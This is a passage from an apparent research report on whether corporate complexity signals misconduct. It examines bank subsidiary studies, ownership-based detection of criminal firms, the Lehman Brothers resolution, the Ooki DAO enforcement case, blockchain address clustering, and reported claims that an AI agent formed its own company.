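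They also had good reason not to measure complexity by counting subsidiaries, since a count misses growth in existing ones. They first sorted banks with an index that adds up the squared shares of each type of subsidiary. A group with eight commercial banks and two securities firms scores 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²), and a group with only commercial banks scores 1. If each securities firm becomes ten times larger, the score stays at 0.68. Many subsidiaries did grow this way after deregulation, so an outsider counting entities would have missed much of the expansion.

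Complexity does not necessarily increase risk. Correa and Goldberg point out in *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* that a bank with many businesses may be harder to control but also less dependent on any one of them. They add that the net effect on risk may depend on how well the bank is governed.

### Ownership chains and financial crime

Criminals sometimes hide behind long chains of companies. In one Italian case, associates of a Cosa Nostra family used such a chain to gain a monopoly on logistics and security services for a large food retailer and the local court. In a 2021 conference draft, *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues tested whether ownership structures could help identify such companies among 3.06 million in nine European countries.

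Each company received three scores. The first measured how many steps separated the company from its ultimate owners, compared with companies of similar size in the same sector. One step means direct ownership, and the average was 1.23 steps, so long chains are unusual. The second score was the share of the company's owners and intermediate companies in countries on official tax or money-laundering lists. The third was the share of its ultimate owners that were trusts, foundations or similar bodies.

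The researchers trained several models to recognise companies that a commercial database had linked to sanctions or enforcement, or whose owners it had. They trained on 80 percent of each sample and tested on the rest. These are the results for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which flagged a company if its estimated probability was above 50 percent:

| What the model tried to detect | Recall | Precision | Overall accuracy | Share of all companies |
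|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the company | 83.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 0.004% |
| Enforcement against the company | 67.9% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 0.087% |
| Sanctions on an owner | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.5% | 0.064% |
| Enforcement against an owner, outside the UK | 61.5% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 1.1% |
| Enforcement against an owner, UK only | 54.8% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 50.6% |

About half the companies in each sample were positive cases, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Precision would be far lower in ordinary use, because positive cases are so rare outside the UK.

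The first row is the least reliable. The sample had only 117 sanctioned companies, so the researchers drew from them repeatedly to get 1,170 records. They seem to have done this before setting the test data aside. If so, nearly every sanctioned company in the test data was also in the training data, and the test does not show how the model would perform on new companies.

The models also used each company's country and sector, so their performance does not reflect the value of ownership information alone. About 32 percent of the sanctioned companies were Dutch and 33 percent were in finance, compared with 9 and 6 percent of the other companies, so a model could have predicted sanctions fairly well without ownership information. Still, the complexity score was statistically significant for enforcement against companies, while the other two ownership scores were not.

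Recall can be misleading on its own. For the UK, a different type of model flagged 87 percent of the companies whose owners had faced enforcement, but it also flagged 84 percent of the rest.

The published version, Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi (2024), in *Financial crime risk assessment*, covers over 2.6 million firms in eight countries. Dropping the UK from the earlier sample would leave the same coverage. The researchers again conclude that complex structures and owners in high-risk jurisdictions are associated with a higher likelihood of illicit activity.

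Ownership data may not predict misconduct better than ordinary accounts do. Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi (2024) trained a model mainly on the balance sheets of Italian firms, including more than 28,000 that were very likely to have links to organised crime. On firms outside the training data, it correctly classified about 76 percent of the linked firms and 74 percent of the others. Jofre and colleagues' figures for enforcement against companies were 68 and 73 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies define wrongdoing differently.

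### Rival explanations

*Who are our owners?* uses data on 28.7 million shareholders to test whether trade and geographical or cultural closeness, which would suggest legitimate business, explain ownership links between countries. European companies had more owners in tax havens and financially opaque countries than these factors predicted.

| Study | Measure of structure | Outcome | Main controls |
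|---|---|---|---|
| Rozanski and colleagues | Countries and country pairs with subsidiaries | Lower cash tax rates | Disclosure quality |
| Chernobai and colleagues | Expansion beyond ordinary banking | More frequent and costlier operational losses | Size, growth, profitability, capital, mergers, fixed differences between banks |
| Jofre and colleagues | Steps to owners, listed countries, trusts and similar owners | More sanctions and enforcement | Sector, size, country |
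| *Who are our owners?* | Owners' countries | More owners in havens than predicted | Trade, geographical and cultural closeness |

Company size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Chernobai and colleagues control for it directly. Jofre and colleagues control for it more roughly by sorting companies into five size classes within each sector, so companies in the top class still differ widely in size.

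Foreign operations are harder to rule out as the reason for a complex structure. A French subsidiary of a Japanese manufacturer may sit several steps from its ultimate owners for ordinary reasons, and Jofre and colleagues' model does not identify it as part of a multinational. *Who are our owners?* addresses this problem for whole countries but cannot show whether a particular company's foreign owner is innocent. In the tax study, the median US multinational had subsidiaries in ten countries, so a subsidiary in any one of them may reflect a large international business.

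Acquisitions can also leave a group with layers it never designed. Chernobai and colleagues checked that merger activity did not explain their result. Jofre and colleagues could not make a similar check because they had data for only one date, June 2019.

Differences between industries are less of a problem, since Jofre and colleagues control for industry and Chernobai and colleagues compare banks mainly with other banks. But the bank result may not hold for manufacturers or retailers.

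The least resolved issue is how enforcement affects the data. Police and regulators may look first at companies with long ownership chains or links to blacklisted countries. A model trained on their cases would then predict who gets investigated, which may differ from who breaks the law. Such records can also depend on how the data were collected. Jofre and colleagues suggest that better coverage of British cases partly explains the 51 percent figure for the UK. The order of events is unclear too. An owner might add a holding company after being sanctioned, and a single snapshot of the ownership chain would not show which came first.

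The bank study is less exposed to this problem. Moving into securities brought banks under more scrutiny, which could have revealed more losses, but this would not easily explain why losses also rose in ordinary banking. A study of companies inspected at random, whatever their structure, would give a clearer answer for financial crime.

*Analyzing Worldwide Corporate Opacity* (2024), which covers more than 100 million firms, finds that countries with better international ratings for ownership transparency generally have higher opacity scores. This may be because richer countries have more complicated businesses, or better registries that record more of the ownership layers.

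### The level of complexity and a sudden change in it

The research on tax and crime is almost entirely about how complex a corporate group is, while the claim about AI-run organizations is about a rapid increase in complexity. A group that has had 400 subsidiaries for ten years is more complex than one that goes from 20 to 60 in a year, but only the second group is growing.

A pattern found by comparing firms may not hold for changes within a single firm. In the US tax returns, firms with more debt relative to their assets had fewer subsidiaries than other firms of the same size. But when a firm increased its own debt, it tended to have slightly more subsidiaries the following year.

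Changes in a firm's number of subsidiaries may be more informative than the number itself, because a firm's own history is the better guide to how many it should have. By a rough calculation from Agarwal and colleagues' results, predictions based on size, debt, taxes and industry were typically off by a factor of about two. If the prediction was 20 subsidiaries, an actual figure of 10 or 40 would be unremarkable. Adding each firm's own long-run average cut the typical error to about 28 percent, so the usual range would be about 15 to 26.

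Firms also seem slow to form companies in response to new incentives. A US accounting change that took effect after 2008 let firms with partly owned subsidiaries report lower tax rates without changing anything else. Under the change, Verizon's reported rate for 2008 fell from 34.1 to 20.9 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that firms added subsidiaries to take advantage of it.

A jump from 20 to 60 subsidiaries would therefore stand out, but it would not necessarily be suspicious. The model has no variable for acquisitions and uses the previous year's figures, so a firm that bought a competitor with 40 subsidiaries would look abnormal in the year of the deal.

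Chernobai and colleagues provide the only evidence here that connects a change in complexity with later harm. The change was a gradual expansion of business, and everyone could see that new rules had allowed it, so it differs from an unexplained burst of new companies. The losses appeared on average about four years after the events behind them began.

A direct test would require entity lists for many firms over many years. Researchers would have to exclude increases caused by acquisitions and fuller disclosure, then identify the firms whose remaining growth was unusual by their own standards. They would then compare those firms' later record of fraud, losses or enforcement with that of similar firms. To test for opacity to principals, they would also need to find out whether each board knew about the new companies.

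## Lehman Brothers and structures that managers could not follow

The research on expanding US banks measured their losses but did not examine what their managers knew. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 provided more direct evidence. Lehman kept a list of its companies, yet the people who took over the bankrupt group struggled to establish which company owned what. US regulators now require large banks to prepare for this problem with resolution plans, also called living wills.

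### Counting Lehman's companies

Published counts of Lehman's subsidiaries range from 209 to more than 7,000. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, by Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Fleming and Sarkar, gives the lowest count, and IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* gives the highest. *Resolution Authority* (Miller and Horwitz, 2013) gives the figure from Lehman's bankruptcy lawyers. Another count comes from an internal overview that Lehman prepared, apparently in August 2007.

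| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 209 in 21 countries | "Registered subsidiaries" | Fleming and Sarkar |
| Over 1,200 | Subsidiaries in the consolidated accounts | Lehman Brothers |
| Over 6,000 in more than 40 countries | All subsidiaries, fewer than 1,000 of them active | Miller and Horwitz |
| More than 7,000 in 40 countries | "Legal entities" | IFR |

The gap between Lehman's figure and its lawyers' may exist because the lawyers included financing vehicles that Lehman controlled in some sense but kept out of its accounts. Dormant companies cannot easily explain the gap, because a group normally consolidates its dormant subsidiaries too.

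### One business across many companies

Lehman ran itself as a single business with three divisions: capital markets, investment banking and investment management. According to Miller and Horwitz, employees were "largely ignorant of which legal entity employed them". A trader in New York could book a trade in any Lehman company in the world. That company, called the booking entity, became the legal party to the contract even if it did not employ the trader.

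Cash also moved between the group's companies. Each night the parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc., collected the group's cash, and the next day it sent money to the companies that needed it. If a London subsidiary ended the day with $400 million in cash, overnight it held only a $400 million claim on its parent. In ordinary times this made little difference, because each morning the parent sent back whatever the subsidiary needed.

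The group also ran on 2,700 interrelated computer programs, so one company's records could depend on a system that another company operated.

### What happened at bankruptcy

The parent filed for bankruptcy at about 2 a.m. on a Monday, before it would normally have sent out that day's cash. A subsidiary like the imagined London company became a creditor in a case that eventually drew about 67,000 claims.

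Insolvency law deals mainly with individual companies, not corporate groups. By early October the parent and its main US subsidiaries were in Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a bankrupt company keep control of its assets while it settles with creditors. A separate law for brokerages applied to Lehman Brothers Inc., which employed most of the New York staff. UK law applied to the main London company, Lehman Brothers International (Europe). Miller and Horwitz count more than 80 early proceedings in at least 16 jurisdictions, and more than 100 by 2013. Fleming and Sarkar refer to the laws of more than 80 jurisdictions, but they probably mean proceedings, since they place the subsidiaries in only 21 countries.

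Each administrator worked for the creditors of a particular company, and foreign administrators quickly began selling assets to raise cash for their own proceedings. In the United States, the New York Fed lent to Lehman Brothers Inc. to keep it running until Barclays bought its business a week later, but the parent and the rest of the group could not use the loans.

Lehman's parent company had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' obligations, so its bankruptcy put those subsidiaries in default. Trading partners terminated derivatives, banks kept account balances to cover what Lehman owed them, and funding from the parent stopped. More subsidiaries then had to file for bankruptcy.

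Lehman quickly lost access to its records. Its worldwide financial information system broke down immediately after the UK administrators shut it off. The sale to Barclays took away about 10,000 employees and some of the computer systems. The advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal sent in hundreds of people, whose early work included listing the group's assets and working out how the group was organized. To get data, the parent needed service agreements with Barclays, the Japanese bank Nomura and its own London subsidiary, which administrators now controlled.

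The companies also had to settle what they owed one another. They used the group's last closed accounts for ordinary balances and end-of-day market prices for trades. Some disputes over these debts lasted for years. A blog post, ElevenFlo's *Lehman Brothers Inc*, reports that the US brokerage settled about $38 billion of claims with its British and Japanese affiliates in January 2015. The parent's case was still open in 2026, according to another ElevenFlo post.

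Creditors' recoveries depended heavily on which Lehman company owed them money. Fleming and Sarkar found that creditors of three derivatives subsidiaries recovered everything, but the parent's senior unsecured creditors had so far recovered less than creditors of comparable failed firms usually do.

### What Lehman's managers knew

Lehman's overview is good evidence that its managers knew, at least roughly, which companies they had, though a manager may know that a company exists without knowing what it owns. The overview sorted the companies into three regions and three tiers. The top tier contained entities that had over $1 billion in adjusted gross assets, were regulated, or needed close monitoring for reasons such as loan conditions. The middle tier contained entities with assets over $50 million, and the lowest contained the rest, apparently about 90 percent of the total.

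The overview contains errors. Its regional totals add up to about 955 companies instead of 1,200, and its Asia-Pacific page repeats the names on the Americas page. Some of its European "entities" are branches, which are not separate companies. Still, the regional pages put about 115 entities in the top two tiers, or just under 10 percent of 1,200, so the companies missing from the regional totals were probably small. Miller and Horwitz do not report anyone discovering a subsidiary that was unknown to head office.

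The evidence is of confusion about which Lehman company held an asset, owed a debt or employed someone. Much of it concerns traders and other staff rather than principals, and comes from lawyers who had some reason to stress the chaos they inherited. But directors who managed by division would have relied on the same records. While the systems and staff were in place, somebody could presumably look up the answer. Lehman was therefore partly opaque to its principals, because they depended on shared systems to connect assets to companies, and those systems failed when the companies separated.

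Lehman's executives also avoided planning for bankruptcy because they still hoped for a deal and feared that planning would bring about the failure, according to Valukas, the court-appointed examiner whose findings Fleming and Sarkar summarize. The executives hired bankruptcy lawyers only on 10 September. Valukas reported that the abrupt filing may have cost as much as $75 billion, partly through losses on derivatives. Fleming and Sarkar note a contrary view that the derivatives losses were not substantial, because the court later overturned some of the trading partners' overstated claims.

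The confusion came from where Lehman booked its trades, staff and cash, which a complete list of its companies would not have shown. The confusion could have grown worse even if Lehman had formed no new companies.

### Leverage and short-term funding

The number of subsidiaries does not explain why Lehman failed. Miller and Horwitz blame its borrowing, which they say often exceeded 40 times its equity. At that ratio, a fall of about 2.4 percent in the value of the assets eliminates the equity. The parent's bankruptcy petition listed assets of $634 billion and liabilities of $611 billion, which implies a lower but still high ratio of about 27.

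Lehman also financed long-term investments in property and private equity with overnight loans, which lenders could decline to renew. In the week before the filing, it had to hand over at least $15 billion in cash and securities as collateral, mostly to JPMorgan Chase.

Later arguments were also about Lehman's finances. JPMorgan's chief risk officer told the FCIC, the US commission that investigated the crisis, that Lehman was solvent in accounting terms but highly leveraged. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told the commission he believed Lehman had a hole in its capital. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, examines the Federal Reserve's claim that it could not rescue Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral.

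Other banks had more subsidiaries than Lehman and did not go bankrupt, so a large number of subsidiaries was not enough to bring a bank down. Carmassi and Herring (2016), in *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, count 2,374 majority-owned subsidiaries at Citigroup in November 2007, 1,918 at Deutsche Bank and 1,410 at Bank of America. They studied banks that regulators considered systemically important in 2013, so their data cannot show whether failed banks had been unusually complex.

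Lehman's structure made its failure harder to sort out, but Fleming and Sarkar trace much of the difficulty to its derivatives, which involved more than 900,000 contracts.

### Resolution plans

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to explain how they could go through bankruptcy in a rapid and orderly way. A bank must identify which of its companies carry on each main business and which ones the rest of the group cannot operate without. A small subsidiary can be critical if, for example, it runs the payroll or the trading systems. Carmassi and Herring call this mapping a formidable challenge at banks that manage by business line. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one (Federal Reserve, 2025).

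In August 2014, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of eleven of the largest banks. They said the banks had not made, or even identified, the structural changes needed for an orderly failure. For the next round, the regulators wanted each bank to have "a rational and less complex legal structure" that matched its companies to its business lines. If a bank did not comply, they could ultimately force it to sell businesses.

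### Whether banks became simpler

The 29 banks in Carmassi and Herring's study had an average of 500 majority-owned subsidiaries in 2002, 1,078 at the end of 2011 and 1,002 two years later. The researchers suggest that regulatory and market pressure may have started to reverse the growth, but the fall was uneven. For JPMorgan Chase, their two sources even disagree about its direction:

| Source for JPMorgan Chase | After its 2008 acquisitions | 2013 | Change |
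|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve data | 5,384 | 4,059 (June) | −25% |
| Bankscope, a commercial database | 1,000 (December 2008) | 1,246 (December) | +25% |

The Federal Reserve defines control as at least 25 percent ownership and includes some other entities of interest in its data, while Bankscope counts only majority-owned companies. The decline in the Federal Reserve data seems to have continued, since JPMorgan's count had fallen to 2,051 in a 2016 comparison by Citizens for Tax Justice.

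Acquisitions had caused much of the earlier growth. JPMorgan's subsidiary count in Federal Reserve data rose from 1,569 to 3,406 in 2004, the year it bought Bank One. Across the 29 banks, buying a large bank was associated with about 44 percent more subsidiaries afterwards when the acquired bank had as many subsidiaries as the buyer. A bank's size had no statistically significant effect once the researchers allowed for changes over time.

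Regulation also increases the number of subsidiaries. The largest banks had 2.6 times as many majority-owned subsidiaries as the largest non-financial firms, and Carmassi and Herring attribute the difference mainly to rules that make banks separate their activities.

Carmassi and Herring also suspect "lackadaisical housekeeping". Forming a new company may sometimes be easier than finding a suitable one that the bank already owns. If so, some growth in entity counts would be a sign that managers cannot easily tell which companies their own group contains. Carmassi and Herring offer this as a possibility and do not measure it.

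### What an entity count measures

Carmassi and Herring defend counting subsidiaries as a starting point for judging how hard a bank would be to resolve, because the authorities might have to put each company through some legal procedure. Their count also has a correlation of 0.5 with an index of the Basel Committee's indicators of complexity, which do not include the number of subsidiaries.

They acknowledge that the count includes shells that would unwind automatically and pose no danger, but leaves out foreign branches, which a host country might seize and treat like local subsidiaries.

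A count of subsidiaries can also miss vehicles that a bank has designed to fall outside its control on paper. In one case, a bank moved billions of dollars of troubled mortgage securities into a Cayman company. Outside shareholders supplied 3.5 percent of the company's funding. The bank lent the other 96.5 percent and guaranteed the shareholders against loss, so it kept most of the risk without owning the company.

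Most subsidiaries are tiny. Citigroup had 1,945 in June 2014, but only 31 were known to have more than $10 billion in assets. It could have dissolved a thousand shell companies without making a failure much easier to manage, but moving one trading desk's contracts into the right company might have helped a lot.

### Reviews and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The eight largest US banks and 56 foreign banks had to file new resolution plans by 1 July 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), issued with the FDIC on 22 May, says the regulators found no shortcomings or deficiencies. They also accepted that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed weaknesses in how their 2023 plans handled derivatives. The largest US banks must file again in 2027, according to regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest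 banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026).

In late September, the regulators gave feedback to 15 other groups. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the regulators doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but issued no formal deficiencies. American Express (2025) explains in its plan that a 2019 rule had exempted it from filing, but the requirement applied again from August 2024, when the company moved into a stricter regulatory category.

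Even if a bank's plan passes review, its managers might not be able to follow the structure in a crisis. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks, abstained from the FDIC's vote on the May letters. Gould (2026) argues that a large bank's failure would "almost certainly not" follow its plan. He also objects that regulators have used feedback letters to add costly requirements without consultation, including proof that a bank's planned procedures work. Such proof seems more useful than a tidy list of companies, because Lehman's list helped little when its systems shut down.

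The FDIC has proposed changing a separate rule on resolution plans for insured banks. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) describes a shift from long strategies to the operational information the FDIC would need when a bank fails. The June proposal would remove more than half of the required content. It would also raise the threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, exempting 16 of the 48 banks the rule covers, according to National Mortgage News.

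Another FDIC proposal, from 17 September, could reduce the number of bank subsidiaries more directly. Mondaq's *FDIC Board Proposes Two New Rules And Rescinds A 2016 Supervisory Statement* (2026) says that friction in the approval process had deterred banks from merging their own subsidiaries. Under the proposal, some of these mergers could get approval about five business days after meeting the filing conditions. If many banks used the faster route, their entity counts would fall with little change in their businesses.

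## Ooki DAO and organizations outside company registries

Unlike Lehman Brothers and the other organizations examined so far, which acted through registered companies even when these were hard to follow, Ooki DAO ran a trading business without one. It was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that holds assets and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, with or without a registered company. Its founders had run the same business through a Delaware company until August 2021, when they handed control to the holders of its digital tokens. A year later a US regulator sued the DAO, which had no address where court papers could be delivered.

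### Wallets, smart contracts and keys

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions, kept jointly by many computers. A wallet stores secret codes called private keys. Anyone who has the key to an address on the ledger can spend what the address holds. Wallet software generates the keys itself, so a person, a company or an AI agent can create an address without going through a registrar or giving a name. Everyone can then see the address's transactions, but not necessarily who controls it.

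New blockchain addresses are an even worse measure of growth than new companies, because they cost almost nothing and one person can create thousands of them.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold assets and move them when its conditions are met. The founders' company, bZeroX LLC, built its trading platform from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A customer who expected the price of ether, a currency, to rise would deposit collateral. The program then borrowed another currency from a pool funded by other users, bought ether with it and locked the ether until the customer closed the bet.

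People still controlled these programs. The *Order Instituting Proceedings* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, explains that bZeroX kept administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and redirect customers' funds. It used them in February 2020 after attackers exploited the platform. But according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), bZeroX could not find out who the attackers were because it never checked its customers' identities.

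### From a company to token holders

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX and were its only members. On about 23 August 2021 they transferred the administrator keys to the bZx DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO that December. Kistner had told users that the business would be unable to comply when regulators asked it to, because "we've given it all to the community".

From then on, any token holder could propose a change. Members discussed it on an online forum, often held a non-binding poll, and then voted through a smart contract, with votes proportional to the tokens they held. The day after the transfer, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs. The poll approved it unanimously, and the DAO later paid expenses from its treasury of user fees. Customers could trade as before and paid the same kinds of fees.

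Token holders' votes may not have determined who could move the platform's assets. In November 2021 a thief tricked one of the DAO's developers and, through him, allegedly gained access to those assets and stole some. Token holders formally controlled the keys by then, but one developer's access was apparently enough to lose customers' money. Token holders could have seen on the ledger where the money was, but not necessarily how well the people with access protected it.

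### Court papers in a chat box

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered exchange. It could not find an address for the DAO or anyone authorised to accept court papers, so it posted the papers in the help chat box on the DAO's website and on the discussion forum. It then asked the court to accept this as service, the formal delivery of a lawsuit.

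Four groups with an interest in the industry, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected that a DAO is a technology and that suing one is like suing the internet. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejects this argument because the CFTC could have sued bZeroX over its use of the administrator keys, and the token holders now controlled the same keys.

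Judge William Orrick then considered whether the token holders formed an unincorporated association, a group that a court can treat as a legal entity although it never registered as one. Under California law, the members must share a common purpose and act under a common name, and fairness must require recognising the group. Orrick found that Ooki's members shared the purpose of governing the DAO, and that fairness required recognising the group because the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

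The chat box and forum were acceptable because the DAO offered the public no other direct way to reach it. Members also discussed the lawsuit on the forum and held a poll on how to respond, which was good evidence that they had received it. As a precaution, Orrick (2022) had also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner personally, since they still held tokens. The CFTC knew the two men as the founders of bZeroX, but it told the court that it could not identify individual token holders because the DAO was anonymous.

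### A judgment nobody contested

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. *Blockworks' Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests one reason is that anyone who did would have risked being tied to the DAO.

*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) treats the DAO as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act because the Act's definition includes associations. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The judgment also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration. *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) points out that the judgment extended to companies providing the website's hosting or domain name. Taking down the website would make the platform hard for most customers to use, but it would not delete the smart contracts, which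 ran on at least three blockchains.

The case is a weaker precedent than it may appear. In a default judgment the court assumes the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts are true, so nobody tested the CFTC's account of how the DAO worked. The judgment also incorrectly states that the founders admitted in their settlement that the platform was unlawful. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, although they agreed that the CFTC could treat those findings as true in its other cases.

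The case also left open who the members were. The CFTC's complaint described them as holders who had voted their tokens, but Orrick thought that holders who never voted seemed to be members too. CFTC commissioner Mersinger dissented from the action against the DAO, objecting that the voting test "creates inequitable distinctions between token holders" (quoted by JD Supra). Under that test, someone who voted once on an unrelated proposal could become personally liable, while a larger holder who forgot to vote would not. If holding tokens is enough, the membership changes every time somebody buys or sells. An analyst drawing an entity graph would have to choose a definition of membership and a date.

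### What a registry search would have shown

The court papers imply roughly the following results for someone who searched company registries and the blockchain at each stage:

| Date | Event | Company registries | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | bZeroX starts running the platform | A Delaware company and its registered agent | Smart contracts, trades and fees |
| August 2021 | Token holders take control | The same company, with no sign of the transfer | Also binding votes and treasury payments |
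| December 2021 | The DAO becomes Ooki DAO | The same company, no longer in business | Also a new token and new contracts |
| September 2022 | The CFTC sues | Nothing for Ooki DAO | Activity continues |
| June 2023 | The court gives judgment | Nothing for Ooki DAO | No record of who must pay |

Control passed from two known people to an unknown number of mostly anonymous ones without any new registration, so an analyst counting entities would have seen no increase. The founders' public statements and, later, the court file were the most useful records for tracing the change.

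### Grouping addresses by controller

Analysts try to reduce the anonymity of blockchains by working out which addresses have the same controller. A single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs the private key for each one. The usual method for Bitcoin, the multi-input heuristic, therefore assumes that all the addresses funding a payment belong to the same person or organization.

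Suppose one payment draws on addresses A and B, and a later one draws on B and C. The heuristic puts A, B and C in one cluster, even though A and C never appear together. C then receives 2 bitcoin, which its owner spends on a purchase costing 1.5. Ignoring fees, the other 0.5 goes to a new address, D, as change. A second rule would add D to the cluster. If the analyst mistakes the shop's address for the change address, the shop's address joins the cluster instead, along with every address already linked to it.

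Some users deliberately defeat the method with a CoinJoin, a transaction that combines payments from several people. If B's owner joined one with 50 strangers, the heuristic would merge all of them, much as one false match between company records can merge two corporate groups. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) warns that such errors could make a police search or surveillance unlawful, since German and US law require suspicion of the particular person targeted.

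Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the method on addresses that European crypto companies had to report to the authorities. Among the reported addresses alone, it never merged two companies and correctly linked 71 percent of the pairs of addresses belonging to the same company, though one large company accounted for much of this success. When the researchers also included the unreported addresses in each cluster, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44, because clusters often contained only part of a company or mixed it with other addresses. For some companies the method failed almost completely.

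Commercial tracing firms add their own information and may be more cautious. *Ghost Clusters* compares Chainalysis's results with records from three illicit services that the authorities had seized. Chainalysis is the market leader. Its accuracy ranged from 24.54 to 94.85 percent, with fewer than 0.5 percent false positives. An address that it attributed to one of these services very likely belonged to that service, but it could miss many of a service's addresses. Three services are a small sample, and the results may not apply to ordinary businesses.

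Even a perfect cluster does not show who controls its addresses. *BlockSci* (2017) explains that investigators need tags, which are labels that connect addresses to real identities, and that collecting them requires dealing with service providers and cannot be automated on a large scale. One tag can identify a whole cluster. If A, B, C and D belong together and D once sent money to an exchange that checks passports, the exchange may be able to name the customer. That customer may still be acting for somebody else, as a nominee director does.

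### Why the method does not work on Ethereum

Ooki's token holders voted on Ethereum, where these rules are of little use. A Bitcoin payer may have to combine several amounts received earlier and take change, whereas an Ethereum account has a running balance, like a bank account. An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from one account and takes only the amount needed, so there are no joint inputs to link and no change to follow.

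Researchers have had to look for other habits that link accounts to the same owner. *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) describes three that Friedhelm Victor proposed. Two are patterns in how people collect free tokens and authorise others to spend their tokens, and the third is the use of deposit addresses. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal address for paying money in, so two accounts that pay into the same address probably belong to that customer, although one could belong to a friend repaying a debt.

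*Tutela* (2022) applied the deposit rule to Ethereum and sorted 26 million addresses into 2.5 million clusters, an average of about ten each. Its other method used machine learning to find similar accounts and produced 131 million clusters of exactly ten addresses, a size the researchers had set in advance. Neither total estimates how many people or organizations use Ethereum.

### Who holds the votes

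Uncertainty about who controls each account also makes it hard to tell how concentrated power is in a DAO. Voting by tokens favours large holders. Users earned tokens by funding the pool, and Bean and Kistner also received some. The unanimous approval of their budget could reflect broad agreement or the votes of a few large holders.

A measure of voting concentration based on accounts can be too low or too high. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 token accounts. The ten largest hold 6 percent of the votes each, and the other 990 share the remaining 40 percent. No account on the ledger is close to a majority, but if one founder controls nine of the ten largest, that founder has 54 percent and can decide every simple majority vote. Conversely, an account with 54 percent might belong to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers, just as Barclays appeared to own its clients' shares.

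### Putting a DAO on a register

A DAO can make itself easier to find by registering as a limited liability company. Wyoming has allowed this since 2021 and requires these companies to have a registered agent and to give the state a public identifier for any smart contract used directly to run them. The identifier officially links a registered entity to its activity on a blockchain, a link that was missing in Ooki's case. The Marshall Islands passed a law in 2022 that also allows DAOs to register as limited liability companies.

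Wyoming's newer form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, became available in July 2024 for groups of at least 100 members. It gives a DAO legal personality without requiring it to file formation papers, so the state's register cannot show how many DAOs adopted the form in 2025 or 2026.

Registration also does not reveal everything an organization owns. A Wyoming DAO, or an ordinary company, can keep money at blockchain addresses that it never reports to a registry. An entity graph of every registered company would still omit those assets, along with Ooki DAO itself. The blockchain would show the balance at each address, but often not who owned it.

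## Companies formed and run by AI agents

Ooki DAO had no registered company, but an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can also operate through one. In May 2026 the software project ClawBank said that its agent Manfred had formed a company, obtained a tax number and opened a bank account by itself. The only evidence is the developer's own account, and other services that let agents form companies still require an identified human. A Delaware bill would create a type of company that an AI agent manages, though each would still have an owner.

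### What ClawBank said about Manfred

The crypto news site CoinDesk reported the claim that ClawBank's AI agent, Manfred, had formed its own US corporation, and *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) relays the same statements. Manfred had applied to the IRS for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the tax number of a US business, and had a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had formed its own corporation before. Manfred was intended to trade cryptocurrency, but Conder said it could not yet do so.

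A state filing, not an EIN, creates a US company. That filing is the record outsiders could most easily check, because the IRS does not publish a register of ordinary businesses' tax numbers and a bank will not normally confirm a customer's account to a stranger. Griffin's account gives neither the state nor the company's registered name, and ClawBank's published claims do not identify the filing, so readers cannot look it up. Other accounts call the company a limited liability company (LLC), not a corporation.

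The published accounts also don't establish which human, if any, signed. Some blog posts claim that nobody did, while others report that Conder signed as legal guarantor or that a human had to co-sign the first filing. None of them reproduces a signed document. Griffin notes that US law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities, and that a human developer is behind ClawBank. Most plausibly, an agent filled in and submitted the forms for a company that some person was legally responsible for.

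In July, ClawBank and a partner, Shodai, also claimed that two incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. Conder said he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. If that is accurate, a human decided that there should be a deal, and the agents chose the deal and its terms.

### Formation services that agents can use

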